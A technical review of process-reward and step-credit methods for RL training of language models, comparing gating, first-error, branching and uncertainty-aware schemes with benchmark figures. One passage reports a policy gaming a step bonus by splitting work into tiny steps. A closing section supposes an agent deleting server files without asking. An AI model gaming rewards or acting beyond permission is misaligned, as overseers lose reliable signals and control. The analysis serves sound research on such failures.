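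The gate makes the largest difference, raising the crude PRM product from 10.0 to 26.7, while VeriGate's finer step credit adds only about one more point. The evidence for using PRM scores over a better outcome-only method is weaker, since Dr. GRPO reaches 26.6 without them and beats VeriGate on MATH-500. The ungated PRM did little damage to the 7-billion-parameter policy, so the smaller policy's collapse may not be typical.

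The paper's abstract gives average improvements of about 20% and 12% for the two sizes. These are averages of relative gains, so benchmarks with low starting scores weigh heavily. At 7B, AIME rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, which is only one more problem out of 30 but counts as a 50% gain and accounts for most of the 12%. Without AIME, the mean relative gain is about 4%. Accuracy over all six benchmarks rose by 1.6 percentage points.

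Two further experiments support using PRM scores only where outcome rewards give no signal. The first trained the small policy on 2,969 MATH problems that still gave no reward after a pass of GRPO. Even the PRM product helped there, averaging 23.4 across six benchmarks, against 14.9 for outcome rewards, and VeriGate averaged 24.7. The second experiment removed the gate and added a weighted outcome reward to every step score. Raising that weight did not consistently improve results.

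As long as the verifier is accurate, VeriGate never uses the PRM to score a correct solution, so an unfamiliar method that reaches the right answer gets full outcome credit. But the PRM can still score a sound new method too low if the policy cannot yet finish it. If one of eight failed attempts starts with an unusual method, the PRM may rank it below seven failed attempts at a standard one. The risk is greater because the gate opens on hard problems, where PRMs make more mistakes. VeriGate also misses the two sign errors in the lucky trajectory, because the right answer keeps the gate shut and the PRM never scores the steps.

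### Step rewards that grow with success

By contrast, He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, make step rewards strongest when the policy already solves the problem and reduce them to zero when every attempt fails. They reason that a policy should explore freely while it is failing and refine its reasoning once it can solve the problem.

The reviewer is a general language model that receives instructions but no special training. It merges neighbouring steps with the same verdict into longer units called thoughts. For a correct solution, it looks for places where the policy noticed a mistake, often marked by a word like "wait". It traces each mistake to the step that caused it and judges the steps in between. Good thoughts receive the ordinary GRPO advantage, while faulty thoughts receive that advantage minus α times the share of correct answers in the group,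 where α is a constant that the developers choose.

With α set to 1, a group of eight gives these advantages inside a correct solution:

| Correct answers in group | Good thought | Faulty thought |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | +1.48 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −0.17 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | −1.00 |

On a hard problem, training still reinforces faulty thoughts, only slightly less than good ones. It starts to discourage them once most attempts succeed. When all eight attempts succeed, the group would provide no training signal under GRPO or VeriGate, but this method still trains the policy to avoid the detours in those attempts.

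For a wrong solution, the reviewer compares the reasoning with the short written answer at the end. Thoughts that the answer relies on get the usual penalty for failure, while those the policy explored and dropped get an advantage of zero because nobody knows whether they were wrong. This avoids penalizing a promising idea that the policy abandoned too soon. If all eight attempts fail, however, the outcome advantages are zero, so every thought gets an advantage of zero.

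He and colleagues compared this method with their own run of GRPO on two policies, averaging accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | With thought rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.1 | 49.6 (4,250 problems) | 50.1 (700 problems) |
| 7B | 63.8 | 65.3 (2,000 problems) | 67.2 (1,070 problems) |

The saving in problems is smaller than it looks, because the team discarded solutions that received no thought rewards, so the policy attempted more problems than were counted. The team also chose the final 1.5B checkpoint partly by its score on one of the test exams. A more robust result is that replacing the 32-billion-parameter reviewer with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the average on four benchmarks only from 51.6 to 51.3. This suggests that spotting an admitted mistake takes much less skill than solving the problem.

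Scoring so few steps weakens oversight. When an answer is correct, the reviewer finds bad reasoning only where the policy has already rejected it. An unfamiliar method carried through without backtracking therefore keeps its full credit, and so does the lucky trajectory, in which the policy never flagged either sign error.

### Separate treatment for right and wrong answers

PROGRS, the centring method from *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, scores every attempt. It adds λ times a process score to the outcome advantage. A right answer keeps its raw process score, while a wrong answer gets its score minus the average among the group's wrong answers. In one example from the paper, the policy's solution to a maximisation problem wrongly set all four variables equal. The write-up was fluent, and the PRM scored it 0.736. The wrong answers in the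 group averaged 0.643, so centring reduced the score to 0.093.

If every attempt in a group fails, the centred scores still rank the failures, as in VeriGate. The PRM also stays active in groups where some attempts succeed and others fail, whereas VeriGate's gate turns it off for those groups.

The paper presents centring as a way to reduce noise without changing the average update. The identity behind this claim holds for a sum over all attempts, but PROGRS centres only the wrong ones. A constant bonus for wrong answers pushes the policy toward them on average, so centring changes the average update by removing that push. The experiments fit this reading. With eight attempts per problem, the 1.5B policy scored 74.9% on MATH-500 with centring and 67.8% without it, slightly below the 68.4% it reached on outcomes alone. A four-attempt variant that subtracted a single average from both right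 and wrong answers scored 63.8%, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS.

These gains did not carry over evenly to a 7B policy. PROGRS beat the stronger of two outcome-only baselines on three benchmarks, including MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%), but lost on the other three, including the AMC 2023 contest (57.0% against 66.0%). Its six-benchmark average was 42.1, almost equal to the baseline's 42.6.

PROGRS never gives a correct solution a negative bonus, but it gives an unfamiliar one a smaller bonus than a familiar one. Since the probabilities of all solutions must add up to one, the unfamiliar solution still tends to become less likely. PROGRS adds to this disadvantage by dividing the solution into windows of three steps and lowering the score of any window whose step scores fluctuate. Suppose the PRM gives three sound steps 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 because the middle one is unfamiliar. Their average is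 0.63, but with the paper's settings the window scores only 0.37. This penalty raised MATH-500 accuracy by three points, so fluctuating scores often do indicate a problem, but they may also indicate a new idea in the middle of a standard argument.

Posterior GRPO, the method for code mentioned earlier, gives its reasoning reward only when the program works. This keeps training from rewarding well-written reasoning that leads to a failed program, and the reviewer can still give a low score to flawed reasoning that happens to produce a working one. However, the reviewer may also misjudge working solutions that were reached in an unfamiliar way.

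As with the weighted sum, that judgment counts most when every answer in the group is right. Such a rule therefore puts the most pressure on unusual reasoning once the policy reliably solves a problem, and it doesn't help when every attempt fails.

### Sparing the steps before the first error

A wrong answer often follows several good steps, as in the near miss, and outcome rewards penalise those steps too. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed attempts and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, these correct openings made up 34% of the steps.

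They also tested whether the openings were useful. On 8 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 exam, a policy failed all 32 full attempts but later succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. But the comparison favours the openings, because the team sampled 32 continuations from each one, so a problem could get up to 1,024 further tries.

Their training method uses the PRM only to find the first error in a failed attempt, defined as the first step scoring below 0.8. Text before that step earns 0.5, text from that step onward earns 0, and a correct solution earns 1 throughout. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward. Suppose a group has two correct solutions and six failed attempts, and each failed attempt has five steps of equal length, with the first error at step four. Each failed attempt averages 0.3, and the whole group averages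 0.475. After the subtraction, the first three steps of a failed attempt get +0.025, so training encourages them slightly, while the last two get −0.475 and are discouraged. If all eight attempts fail this way, the group average is 0.3, and the same steps get +0.2 and −0.3.

As the policy improves, the group average rises above 0.5 and good openings start to receive penalties again. For a policy that already had instruction training, the team prevented this by setting any negative advantage on an opening to zero.

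The policy soon learned to exploit the bonus. A step was whatever text followed a label such as "Step 1" or "Step 2", so the policy split its work into many tiny steps and put more text before the first error. The team then withheld the bonus from a stretch of text just before the error, equal in length to the problem statement. This greatly reduced the number of steps, although the length of that stretch is a rule of thumb.

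The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks. The weighted sum is the formula from the previous section.

| Policy | GRPO | Weighted sum | First-error method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

The PRM lowered accuracy when it scored everything but raised it when used only to locate errors in failures. The trained policies also solved more AIME problems at least once in 128 tries, with the 8B policy's share rising from 53.3% under GRPO to 59.9%. This is consistent with the training method preserving a wider range of approaches, but the test measured correct answers, not how many distinct approaches the policies used.

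Like VeriGate, this rule does not check the steps of correct solutions, so it never penalises unfamiliar reasoning that succeeds, but it also misses every correct answer reached by luck. If the PRM mistakes a sound but unfamiliar step in a failed attempt for the first error, all later steps lose the bonus, even sound ones. In a mixed group, this does little harm compared with ordinary GRPO, which would have penalised the whole attempt anyway. In a group of failures, this rule can penalise the unfamiliar step, whereas GRPO would not.

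### Finding the steps that decide the outcome

The rules so far select steps by the success of the group or the position of an error. In long tasks, steps also differ in how much they affect the result, and most have little effect. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, measured this in an agent that answers factual questions by searching and reading web pages. At each of 294 points, they sampled different next actions, let the agent finish as predictably as possible from each one, and recorded how much the final reward varied. It hardly varied at more than half of the points, but at about 10% the standard deviation exceeded 0.4, which is large for a reward between 0 and 1.

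Measuring every decision this way takes too much computation for training, so CARL uses the policy's uncertainty as a substitute. It samples several possible actions and measures how spread out their probabilities are (their entropy). Entropy was noticeably higher at decisive points than at other points, though the two groups overlapped.

During training, the agent first makes a few complete attempts. The algorithm then returns to the uncertain points it has explored least and tries other actions from there. It values each point by the average result of the branches that follow, and scores each action by the change in value from the point before it to the point after it. If one search query leads to the right answer in three of four continuations and another in one of four, the point before them is worth 0.5, and the queries score +0.25 and −0.25. The update excludes points with only one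 branch.

On seven question-answering benchmarks, with up to 32 actions per attempt, a 4-billion-parameter agent rose from 59.7% under GRPO to 61.9%. It updated on 32 actions per question instead of 115, though it generated somewhat more actions during sampling. The ablations, run with a limit of 10 actions, show where the gain came from:

| Version of CARL | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 60.5 |
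| Also updates on actions at unbranched points | 59.4 |
| Branches at random points | 58.1 |
| Gives each action the final outcome reward | 55.0 |

Leaving out the less important steps added about one point. Measuring each action's own effect mattered much more.

CARL has no reviewer to reject an action for looking strange, so if the policy tries an unfamiliar query at a branching point and it leads to right answers, training reinforces it. But when the policy is confident in a habitual choice, entropy is low, so CARL is unlikely to branch there and discover a better alternative. CARL also cannot detect a right answer reached through bad reasoning. Reading and summarising sources turned out to be less decisive than choosing what to search for, so an agent that misreads its sources but still answers correctly may get no correction at those steps.

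Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, looked for decisive steps in failed attempts. They started with an 8-billion-parameter agent and used a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to suggest and score alternatives.

1. They collected tasks on which the agent failed.
2. At each step, the stronger model proposed five other actions.
3. They kept a step as a candidate if the agent's action scored below 0.45 and at least one alternative scored above 0.65.
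4. They substituted the alternative and let the original agent finish the task.
5. If it now succeeded, the two actions became a training pair, and training taught the agent to prefer the alternative.

This method put training signals on 16% of the steps. On 103 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, the agent improved from 35.9% to 49.5%, while an agent trained on scores for every step reached only 38.9%. On XBench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 search tasks, the agent trained with this method rose from 23% to 29%.

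Checking the result mattered more for accuracy than the scores did. Without the check (step 4), accuracy on GAIA fell to 43.6%, despite six times as many training pairs. Without the scores, accuracy was 48.5%, but the method needed 1,967 pairs instead of 671. The reviewer mainly saved work by identifying promising places, and the outcome then showed whether it had been right.

The check is less conclusive than "verified" suggests. An agent that succeeds on a third of its tasks might sometimes succeed on a second try without the substitution, and the procedure doesn't rerun the original action for comparison. Part of the gain also comes from copying a stronger model. Accuracy reached 42.7% when both actions in each pair came from the agent itself.

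Successful attempts never go through this process, so it doesn't discourage unfamiliar approaches that work. It also doesn't catch bad reasoning in those attempts. In failed attempts, the preferred action must be one that the stronger model both proposed and scored highly, so the agent can learn steps that are new to it, but not steps that the stronger model wouldn't score highly.

### How far back an outcome can reach

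Both CARL and the method of Li and colleagues use final outcomes to judge single steps. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) asks how far back from the outcome this can work. Suppose we want to tell from final results alone whether step t in a chain of H steps tends to be sound or faulty. The two cases lead to different distributions of results, but later steps blur the difference because they can introduce errors after a sound step or correct a faulty one.

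Emadi measures the initial difference with a quantity written Δ² and assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction η of it. After the remaining H − t steps, at most η^(H−t) · Δ² is left. The number of outcomes needed to tell the two cases apart grows as one over that amount. With n outcomes available, the furthest step that anyone could hope to judge lies about

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps before the end. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. With η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and n = 10,000, it is ln(2,000)/0.1625, or about 47 steps. Ten times as many outcomes would extend it by only 14 steps. Judging a step 100 steps before the end would take about 57 million.

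Modest rates of error and recovery are enough to produce an η of 0.85. If a line of reasoning is always either sound or faulty, and each step has a 4% chance of switching it in either direction, η is about 0.85. With η = 0.90, the horizon extends to 72 steps. More attempts at the same problem help less than independent attempts would, because their results tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, any number of attempts is worth at most ten independent ones.

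A checkpoint is a step that someone labels directly, which restarts the signal's decay. If every step blurs the signal equally, even spacing is best, because the hardest step to judge is the one furthest from the next checkpoint. A 200-step chain with a horizon of 47 would need at least four checkpoints, such as one every 40 steps. Stretches that blur the signal faster need checkpoints closer together. To keep the number of samples manageable as chains get longer, the number of checkpoints has to grow nearly in proportion to the chain length H, roughly as H/log H.

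The same arithmetic also limits how much the lost signal matters for accuracy. At the edge of the 47-step horizon, taking a faulty step instead of a sound one lowers the chance of a right answer by less than one percentage point, though many such steps together could matter. A developer who cares whether the reasoning is sound has more reason to inspect these steps than one who cares only about accuracy.

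In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with Emadi's. They proved that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. They suggest that any performance gap probably comes from the algorithms rather than from missing information. They also proved that, given a verifier or the ability to continue from any step, a policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal PRM. CARL estimates this kind of quantity from its branches.

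The two results rest on different assumptions. Coverage means, roughly, that the training data visit the situations a better policy would encounter often enough to learn from them. According to Emadi, long reasoning chains don't meet this condition, because the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with length. Liu, Yu and colleagues similarly showed that, in a simplified tree of reasoning steps where correct paths are rare, outcome rewards need a number of samples exponential in the depth, while rewards for good openings need a number roughly proportional to it. Which result applies depends on how often the policy already comes close to good solutions. The experiments don't show which result applies to chains of hundreds of steps. Emadi's test on a language model used GSM8K, whose solutions are much shorter than 47 steps.

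Emadi also assumes that a correct label is available at any chosen checkpoint. This may be reasonable when a proof checker supplies the labels, but for an unfamiliar step, getting a correct label is the main difficulty. Emadi acknowledges that a proof step may look irregular and still be valid in context. Jia and colleagues' result does not need a reviewer, but it requires coverage, which is least likely for methods the policy rarely tries. An unfamiliar method can therefore fall outside both guarantees, because the policy tries it too rarely for outcomes to show its value and no reviewer can label its steps reliably.

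## What to do with a step the reviewer is unsure about

An unreliable score does less harm when the reviewer can flag it as unreliable. The training procedure could then request a better label, skip the step or give the score less weight. An ordinary PRM can't flag unreliable scores because it returns only one number per step. A score of 0.5 might mean that half of all attempts continued from that step succeed, or that the PRM lacks the information to judge the step. Several methods therefore add a measure of confidence and use it to decide how to treat doubtful steps.

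### Ambiguity, sampling noise and unfamiliarity

Some steps are ambiguous. For example, a solution to the fraction problem might include the line "the numerator is probably quite large", which is true of 14 but too vague to help much. Two labellers who fully understood the line could still mark it differently. Asking ten more would only measure the disagreement, and resolving it requires a clearer definition of a good step.

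Other labels are doubtful because they rest on too few samples. If six of eight continuations succeed, the success label is 0.75, but its standard error is 0.15, so the true chance could easily be 0.6 or 0.9. More continuations would narrow the range, though often at great cost. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, measured how a model's chance of finishing correctly changes from one step to the next. With 16 continuations before and after each step, only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes stood out from the noise, depending on the model. In one solution the chance fell from 0.89 to 0.19, yet no single step showed a statistically clear drop. The number of continuations needed on each side of a step is roughly

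n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the success rate and δ the change to detect. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, n is about 1,600.

The third reason a reviewer may be unsure is that the step is unlike anything they have seen. Rereading it won't help if they lack the relevant knowledge, and sampling more continuations may not help because the model that writes them may also be unable to use the method. Someone else has to judge the step, or it has to be judged by the final result.

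When developers collect labels, they treat a reviewer's low confidence in a step as a reason to look at it more closely, but when they compute a reward, they may leave the step unscored. Both policies can be called "uncertainty-aware," though the first gives an unfamiliar step the most careful review and the second gives it none.

### Getting a better label

ActPRM, which Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, uses low confidence to decide where to spend money on labels. Its PRM has many small output layers, called heads, on one shared network. Each head scores every step, and the method works as follows:

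1. For each step, compute the average of the heads' scores and their standard deviation.
2. Call the step uncertain if the average lies between 0.05 and 0.95, or if the standard deviation exceeds 0.005.
3. If any step up to and including the first predicted error is uncertain, send the whole solution to a stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, for labelling.
4. Skip the other solutions and train the PRM only on the labelled ones.

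A step is uncertain if its average score is not close enough to 0 or 1, as when every head scores it at 0.8, or if the heads' scores vary too much, as when they average 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Using both tests worked better than using either alone.

On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM matched full labelling with half the labels, scoring an F1 of 67.3 on ProcessBench. Using a randomly chosen half of the labels gave a score 3.3 points lower. The team then ran the method over more than a million unlabelled solutions and kept about 60% of them. The resulting PRM scored 75.0, which was 0.7 points above an earlier model, UniversalPRM, at an estimated fifth of its labelling cost.

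These savings apply to training a PRM. Duan and colleagues didn't use the method to reward a policy, and it selects whole solutions rather than single steps. The same idea could work during policy training as escalation, which means sending a doubtful step to a slower, more careful review.

This approach helps with a sound but unfamiliar step if the heads disagree about it and the stronger model labels it correctly. But if all the heads score the step near 0.02 and were confident about the steps before it, ActPRM treats it as a clear error and skips the solution, so the PRM never receives the label that would correct its score. If QwQ-32B also marks the unfamiliar step as wrong, labelling it makes matters worse, because the PRM is then trained on that mistake.

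### Leaving the step out

Xiong and colleagues (October 2026) train a filter that reads each new step a language model writes and either keeps it or has the model try again. The filter is a small add-on to the same model. In the first round of training, they use labels from continuations and leave out steps whose labels remain unclear.

A step passes if the model's chance of success stays above 70% of what it was at the start of the problem. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts succeed from the start, a rate of 0.75, so the threshold is 0.525. The team samples eight continuations from each step, then 12, then 16, stopping as soon as the estimate is more than one standard error from the threshold. At 16 continuations, the outcomes in this example are:

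- 11 or more successes: label the step "accept"
- 7 to 10 successes: leave the step out
- 6 or fewer successes: label the step "reject" and stop labelling this solution

One standard error is a loose criterion. A step exactly on the threshold would still get a definite label about a third of the time from a single check, and more often with up to three checks. The exclusion removes the closest cases but leaves many doubtful labels in the data.

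The rule deals with sampling noise, so it never excludes a step just for being unfamiliar. An unfamiliar step gets an "accept" if the model can finish from it, as with any success label. But if all the continuations fail, the step gets a confident "reject", even if a better mathematician could finish from there.

Even if a step is left out of the training labels, the trained filter still has to keep or reject similar steps later. It makes this choice for every step until it reaches its limit of 12 rejections per problem. For steps like those left out, it can only extrapolate from the clearer cases.

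A second round of training comes close to a selective mixed reward. The model and filter attempt each problem eight times, and all the filter's decisions in an attempt share one advantage, which is that attempt's outcome reward minus the average across the eight. The filter can therefore learn from final answers about kinds of steps that had no label in the first round. But the step labels and outcome rewards are used in separate rounds rather than combined in one formula, and the model that writes the reasoning stays frozen throughout.

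The model Qwen3-14B averaged 54.5% accuracy on five sets of contest problems without the filter. With the filter, it averaged 64.6% and generated 21% more text. Without the second round, accuracy was 60.0%. These results don't show that leaving out unclear steps helped. The closest experiment tested the decision to stop at the first rejected step instead. It labelled every step below the threshold, including those after the first rejected one, and accuracy fell to 57.1%.

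Human labellers can leave steps out too. For PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels, Lightman and colleagues discarded quality-control labels and labels where the labeller had been unable to complete the task, which reduced the total from about 1.09 million to 800,000. These totals don't show how many labels were discarded for each reason, and the team didn't compare PRMs trained with and without the discarded labels. If labellers gave up most often on the strangest steps, the PRM learned least about those steps but still scores them.

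### Giving a middle value

PRM800K also let labellers mark a step neutral instead of positive or negative. Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two ways. In their main account, it covers ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In their account of the labelling instructions, a neutral step is reasonable, correct, appropriate in context and contains only easily verified computations. A positive step must also make progress, and every other step is negative.

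The first definition lets a labeller who is unsure about a step call it neutral. Read literally, the second requires a negative label for any step whose computation is hard to verify, even if the step is right. Labellers knew the correct final answer, which could help them recognise their own misunderstandings. The team didn't show them a reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route.

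The neutral label let the team put off deciding how to score such steps. The PRM learned a separate probability for each label, so at test time the team could count neutral as positive or as negative. They tried both options with two ways of combining the step scores, taking either the product or the minimum. The table shows how often the PRM then picked a correct answer from 1,860 candidates.

| Treatment of neutral | Product of step scores (%) | Lowest step score (%) |
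|---|---|---|
| Counts as positive | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| Counts as negative | 77.4 | 77.8 |

The largest difference, 0.8 points, is four problems out of 500. So the choice barely mattered for picking answers, but it could matter more in training. Early in data collection, labellers helped build solutions one step at a time, and these solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress. A policy that received full credit for neutral steps would be rewarded for writing such runs.

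The same team also treated some doubtful steps as wrong in smaller experiments, where their large PRM supplied labels for small ones. They counted a step as wrong if the large PRM assigned it more than a 20% chance of being negative, so a step with a 75% chance of being acceptable could be labelled an error. They chose this strict cutoff because the large PRM leaned slightly towards positive labels.

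Another option is half credit, a fixed score of 0.5 for any step the reviewer can't judge. How generous that is depends on how the scores are combined. The unfamiliar solution from the weighted-sum example has three steps scored 0.9 and two that the reviewer doesn't recognise. With half credit for those two, its average is 0.74, not far below the familiar solution's 0.90, but its product is only 0.18, compared with 0.59. Leaving the two steps out gives a product of 0.73, which is higher than the familiar solution's because there are fewer factors below 1.

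### Discounting the score

A fixed middle value ignores whatever the reviewer does know. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, keep the score and attach a measure of how far to trust it. Their model, BetaPRM, predicts two numbers for each step. The first, μ, is the estimated chance that a solution continued from this step reaches the right answer. The second, κ, measures how concentrated the estimate is, and works roughly like the number of past trials behind it. Together they define a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success probability between 0 and 1 is. Its standard deviation is

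σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

For a step with μ = 0.8:

- κ = 4 gives σ = √(0.16/5) ≈ 0.18
- κ = 99 gives σ = √(0.16/100) = 0.04

Subtracting one σ to penalize doubt lowers the first score to 0.62 and the second to 0.76, although the estimated chance of success is the same.

BetaPRM learns κ from counts. Each reasoning step in the training data is labeled with the number of successes in 16 continuations, and the model is trained to maximize the probability of that count. If μ is 0.8 and 13 continuations succeed, the count has a probability of about 23% with κ = 99 and 10% with κ = 4, so training favors the higher κ, which expresses more confidence in μ. If only eight succeed, the probabilities are 0.9% and 3.5%, and the lower κ is favored. A penalty also discourages a high κ when μ is far from the observed success rate.

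The team tested BetaPRM by generating 16 answers to each question in four sets of visual reasoning problems and having different PRMs choose among them. BetaPRM ranked answers by their average μ, minus a penalty for the share of steps whose σ exceeded a limit. A PRM trained on the plain success rate ranked them by its average score alone. BetaPRM chose correctly more often, by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model. Because both the training and the selection rule differed, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from using σ. The two kinds of PRM were about equally good at finding wrong steps.

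Li and colleagues also used σ to decide when to generate more answers. Their procedure stops when one answer leads even after allowing for uncertainty. Otherwise, it takes a strong competing answer, cuts it just before a low-scoring or uncertain step, and has the model write new continuations from there. This used 17% to 34% less text than always generating 16 answers, with slightly higher accuracy. But the procedure spends its extra work on replacing an uncertain step instead of examining it, so the first step it discards could be a sound but unfamiliar one with a high σ.

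BayesianPRM, from *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), discounts uncertain steps more sharply. Twenty heads score each step, and a small network estimates how reliable each head is for that step. The method then multiplies each head's weight by exp(−score/0.05), which favours lower scores so strongly that when heads disagree a lot, the lowest score is effectively the final one. Suppose two equally reliable heads give a step 0.9 and 0.8. The lower one gets 88% of the weight, and the final score is 0.81. If they give it 0.9 and 0.5, the lower one gets more than 99.9%, and the final score is 0.50.

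This caution is needed because PRMs often overestimate success. Their labels may come from the continuations of a strong model, which can finish solutions from steps where the weaker model that the PRM later guides would fail. Caution corrects that bias, but it also lets a single head pull down the score of an unfamiliar step that the other heads rate highly.

### What happens to a sound unfamiliar step

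The table applies each response to the unfamiliar solution and the lucky trajectory, both of which have correct answers. As before, the reviewer scores the three ordinary steps in each solution 0.9 and the two doubtful ones 0.1. For the discount, the doubtful steps have κ = 4 and lose one σ, while the ordinary steps keep their scores.

| Response to the two doubtful steps | Average score, sound unfamiliar solution | Average score, lucky trajectory |
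|---|---|---|
| Use the scores as they are | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Get a correct label | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Leave them out | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Give half credit | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Discount for doubt | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Only a correct label separates the two solutions, so choosing among the other responses means choosing which mistake to risk. Discounting hurts new methods the most, because it lowers a score that is already too low. Leaving the steps out helps new methods the most, but it helps solutions with sign errors just as much.

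### Whether low confidence reveals unfamiliarity

Every response in the table except the first assumes that the reviewer is less confident about unfamiliar steps. If it isn't, an unfamiliar step gets an ordinary low score and no special treatment.

In a related experiment, Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on a large collection of visual problems but held back one set, Geometry3K. The PRM's errors centred on zero for new problems from a set it had trained on, but were substantially larger on Geometry3K. The same model family supplied the continuations in both cases, so a weaker policy cannot explain the difference.

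They also compared the accuracy of three PRMs' scores on four benchmarks. They ran 16 continuations from each step to measure its true success rate. In the table, squared error is the average squared difference between the PRM's score and the measured rate. For the calibration gap, they grouped steps with similar scores and compared each group's average score with its average success rate. Lower is better for both.

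| PRM | Squared error | Calibration gap | Accuracy choosing from 16 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.209 | 0.257 | 54.96 |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.286 | 55.65 |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.186 | 56.50 |

BetaPRM's scores were less accurate than the ordinary PRM's, although it chose slightly better answers. BayesianPRM did best on all three measures, but its calibration error still averaged 19 percentage points. A majority vote among the 16 answers, with no PRM, reached 54.32%, so even the best PRM added only about two points.

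These results show that scores become less accurate on unseen problems and that better modelling reduces the error. They don't show whether σ rises or the heads disagree more when a step is unfamiliar. Also, the problems in Geometry3K are new, but their solutions may use only ordinary geometry rather than new methods.

Confidence may not fall reliably. BetaPRM's κ comes from the same network as its score, and it is trained only on the kinds of steps in the training data. Ensemble heads that share one network can also make the same errors. Both ensemble methods try to prevent this by keeping the heads different from one another. ActPRM starts its heads from different random settings and penalises them for moving far from there, while BayesianPRM adds a fixed random function to each head. But all the heads still depend on the shared network's representation of the step.

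A direct test would be to train the PRM without any solutions that use a particular technique, have experts in that technique label steps that use it, and check whether the PRM's confidence is lower on those steps than on familiar steps of equal quality. The steps the PRM gets wrong would matter most, because a rule that only catches low-confidence steps misses the mistakes the PRM makes with high confidence.

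### From choosing answers to training a policy

None of the experiments above tested abstention in a mixed reward used to train the policy that writes the reasoning. ActPRM used its selection rule to train a PRM, and Xiong and colleagues used their exclusion rule to train a filter for a frozen model. The neutral label, BetaPRM and BayesianPRM were evaluated on finished answers or individual steps, and BetaPRM was also used to guide the generation of further answers.

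Wrongly discounting a step does little harm when a PRM is only choosing an answer. If the PRM passes over an unfamiliar solution for a familiar one that is also correct, the user still gets the right answer, and the model can still write the unfamiliar solution later. In training, the same discount makes the model less likely to write that solution again, and the model may also learn to exploit how unscored steps are rewarded.

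GRPO can turn even a small reduction in score into a large penalty, because its normalization cancels the size of the gap between scores, just as it cancelled λ earlier. In the group of seven familiar correct solutions and one unfamiliar one, half credit therefore protects the unfamiliar solution no better than the reviewer's low scores do. Leaving the two steps out of the average, or labelling them correctly, removes both the gap and the penalty.

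## Scoring only the steps that bear on safety

A selection rule can also choose steps by what they might do. In this kind of mixture, the outcome reward measures how well the policy does the task, and a step reward, usually a penalty, applies only to steps that could cause harm. All other steps get a default value of zero.

No step in the fraction problem can harm anyone, so the reviewer scores nothing and the lucky trajectory gets the same reward as the sound one. Under this proposal, the reviewer therefore doesn't check whether reasoning is sound. The advantage is that the reviewer only has to judge whether a step is acceptable, and the choice of method is left to the outcome reward.

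### A limit on harm or a price for it

Designers can write the proposal in two ways. The constrained form sets a limit, d, on harm:

maximise expected outcome reward, subject to expected cost on selected steps ≤ d

The penalty form subtracts the cost from the reward:

R = outcome reward − λ · (cost on selected steps)

Here λ is a price per unit of cost and can be greater than 1.

Suppose an agent, a model that acts through software tools, has to free up space on a company's server. If it asks before deleting files, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it deletes without asking, it succeeds 90% of the time, but the reviewer gives it a penalty of 1. Success earns a task reward G, so deleting without asking raises the average task reward by 0.3G.

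| Task reward G | Average gain from not asking | Best policy at a price of λ = 1 | Best policy under a limit of d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | Always asks | Skips asking in 5% of attempts |
| 10 | 3 | Never asks | Skips asking in 5% of attempts |

Once G exceeds about 3.3, the penalty form makes the harmful shortcut worthwhile every time, while the limit holds at any G. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, also criticises fixed penalties because they can still favour trajectories that earn a high task reward but exceed the cost budget.

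Training usually enforces the limit through a penalty with an adjustable weight, η, which rises whenever the average cost in a batch exceeds d. In the example, η would settle near 0.3 when G is 1 and near 3 when G is 10, the values at which the shortcut no longer gives a net gain.

The limit applies only to the average. With d = 0.05, the agent may delete files without asking once in 20 attempts, and those deletions could all happen on the same kind of task. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that researchers settle for an average because a stricter limit would have to hold for every response the model could write, which is hard to solve for with a neural network. Setting d to 0 removes the allowance, but then every violation raises η and nothing lowers it, so the constraint becomes a penalty that can only grow.

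*SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a paper on robot planning, gives each type of plan its own band of rewards instead of choosing how heavily to weigh safety against task progress. The bands don't overlap, and any plan that breaks a safety constraint scores below any plan that only misses its goal, so progress on the task can never make up for a breach. The method relies on a program that checks each plan against written constraints.

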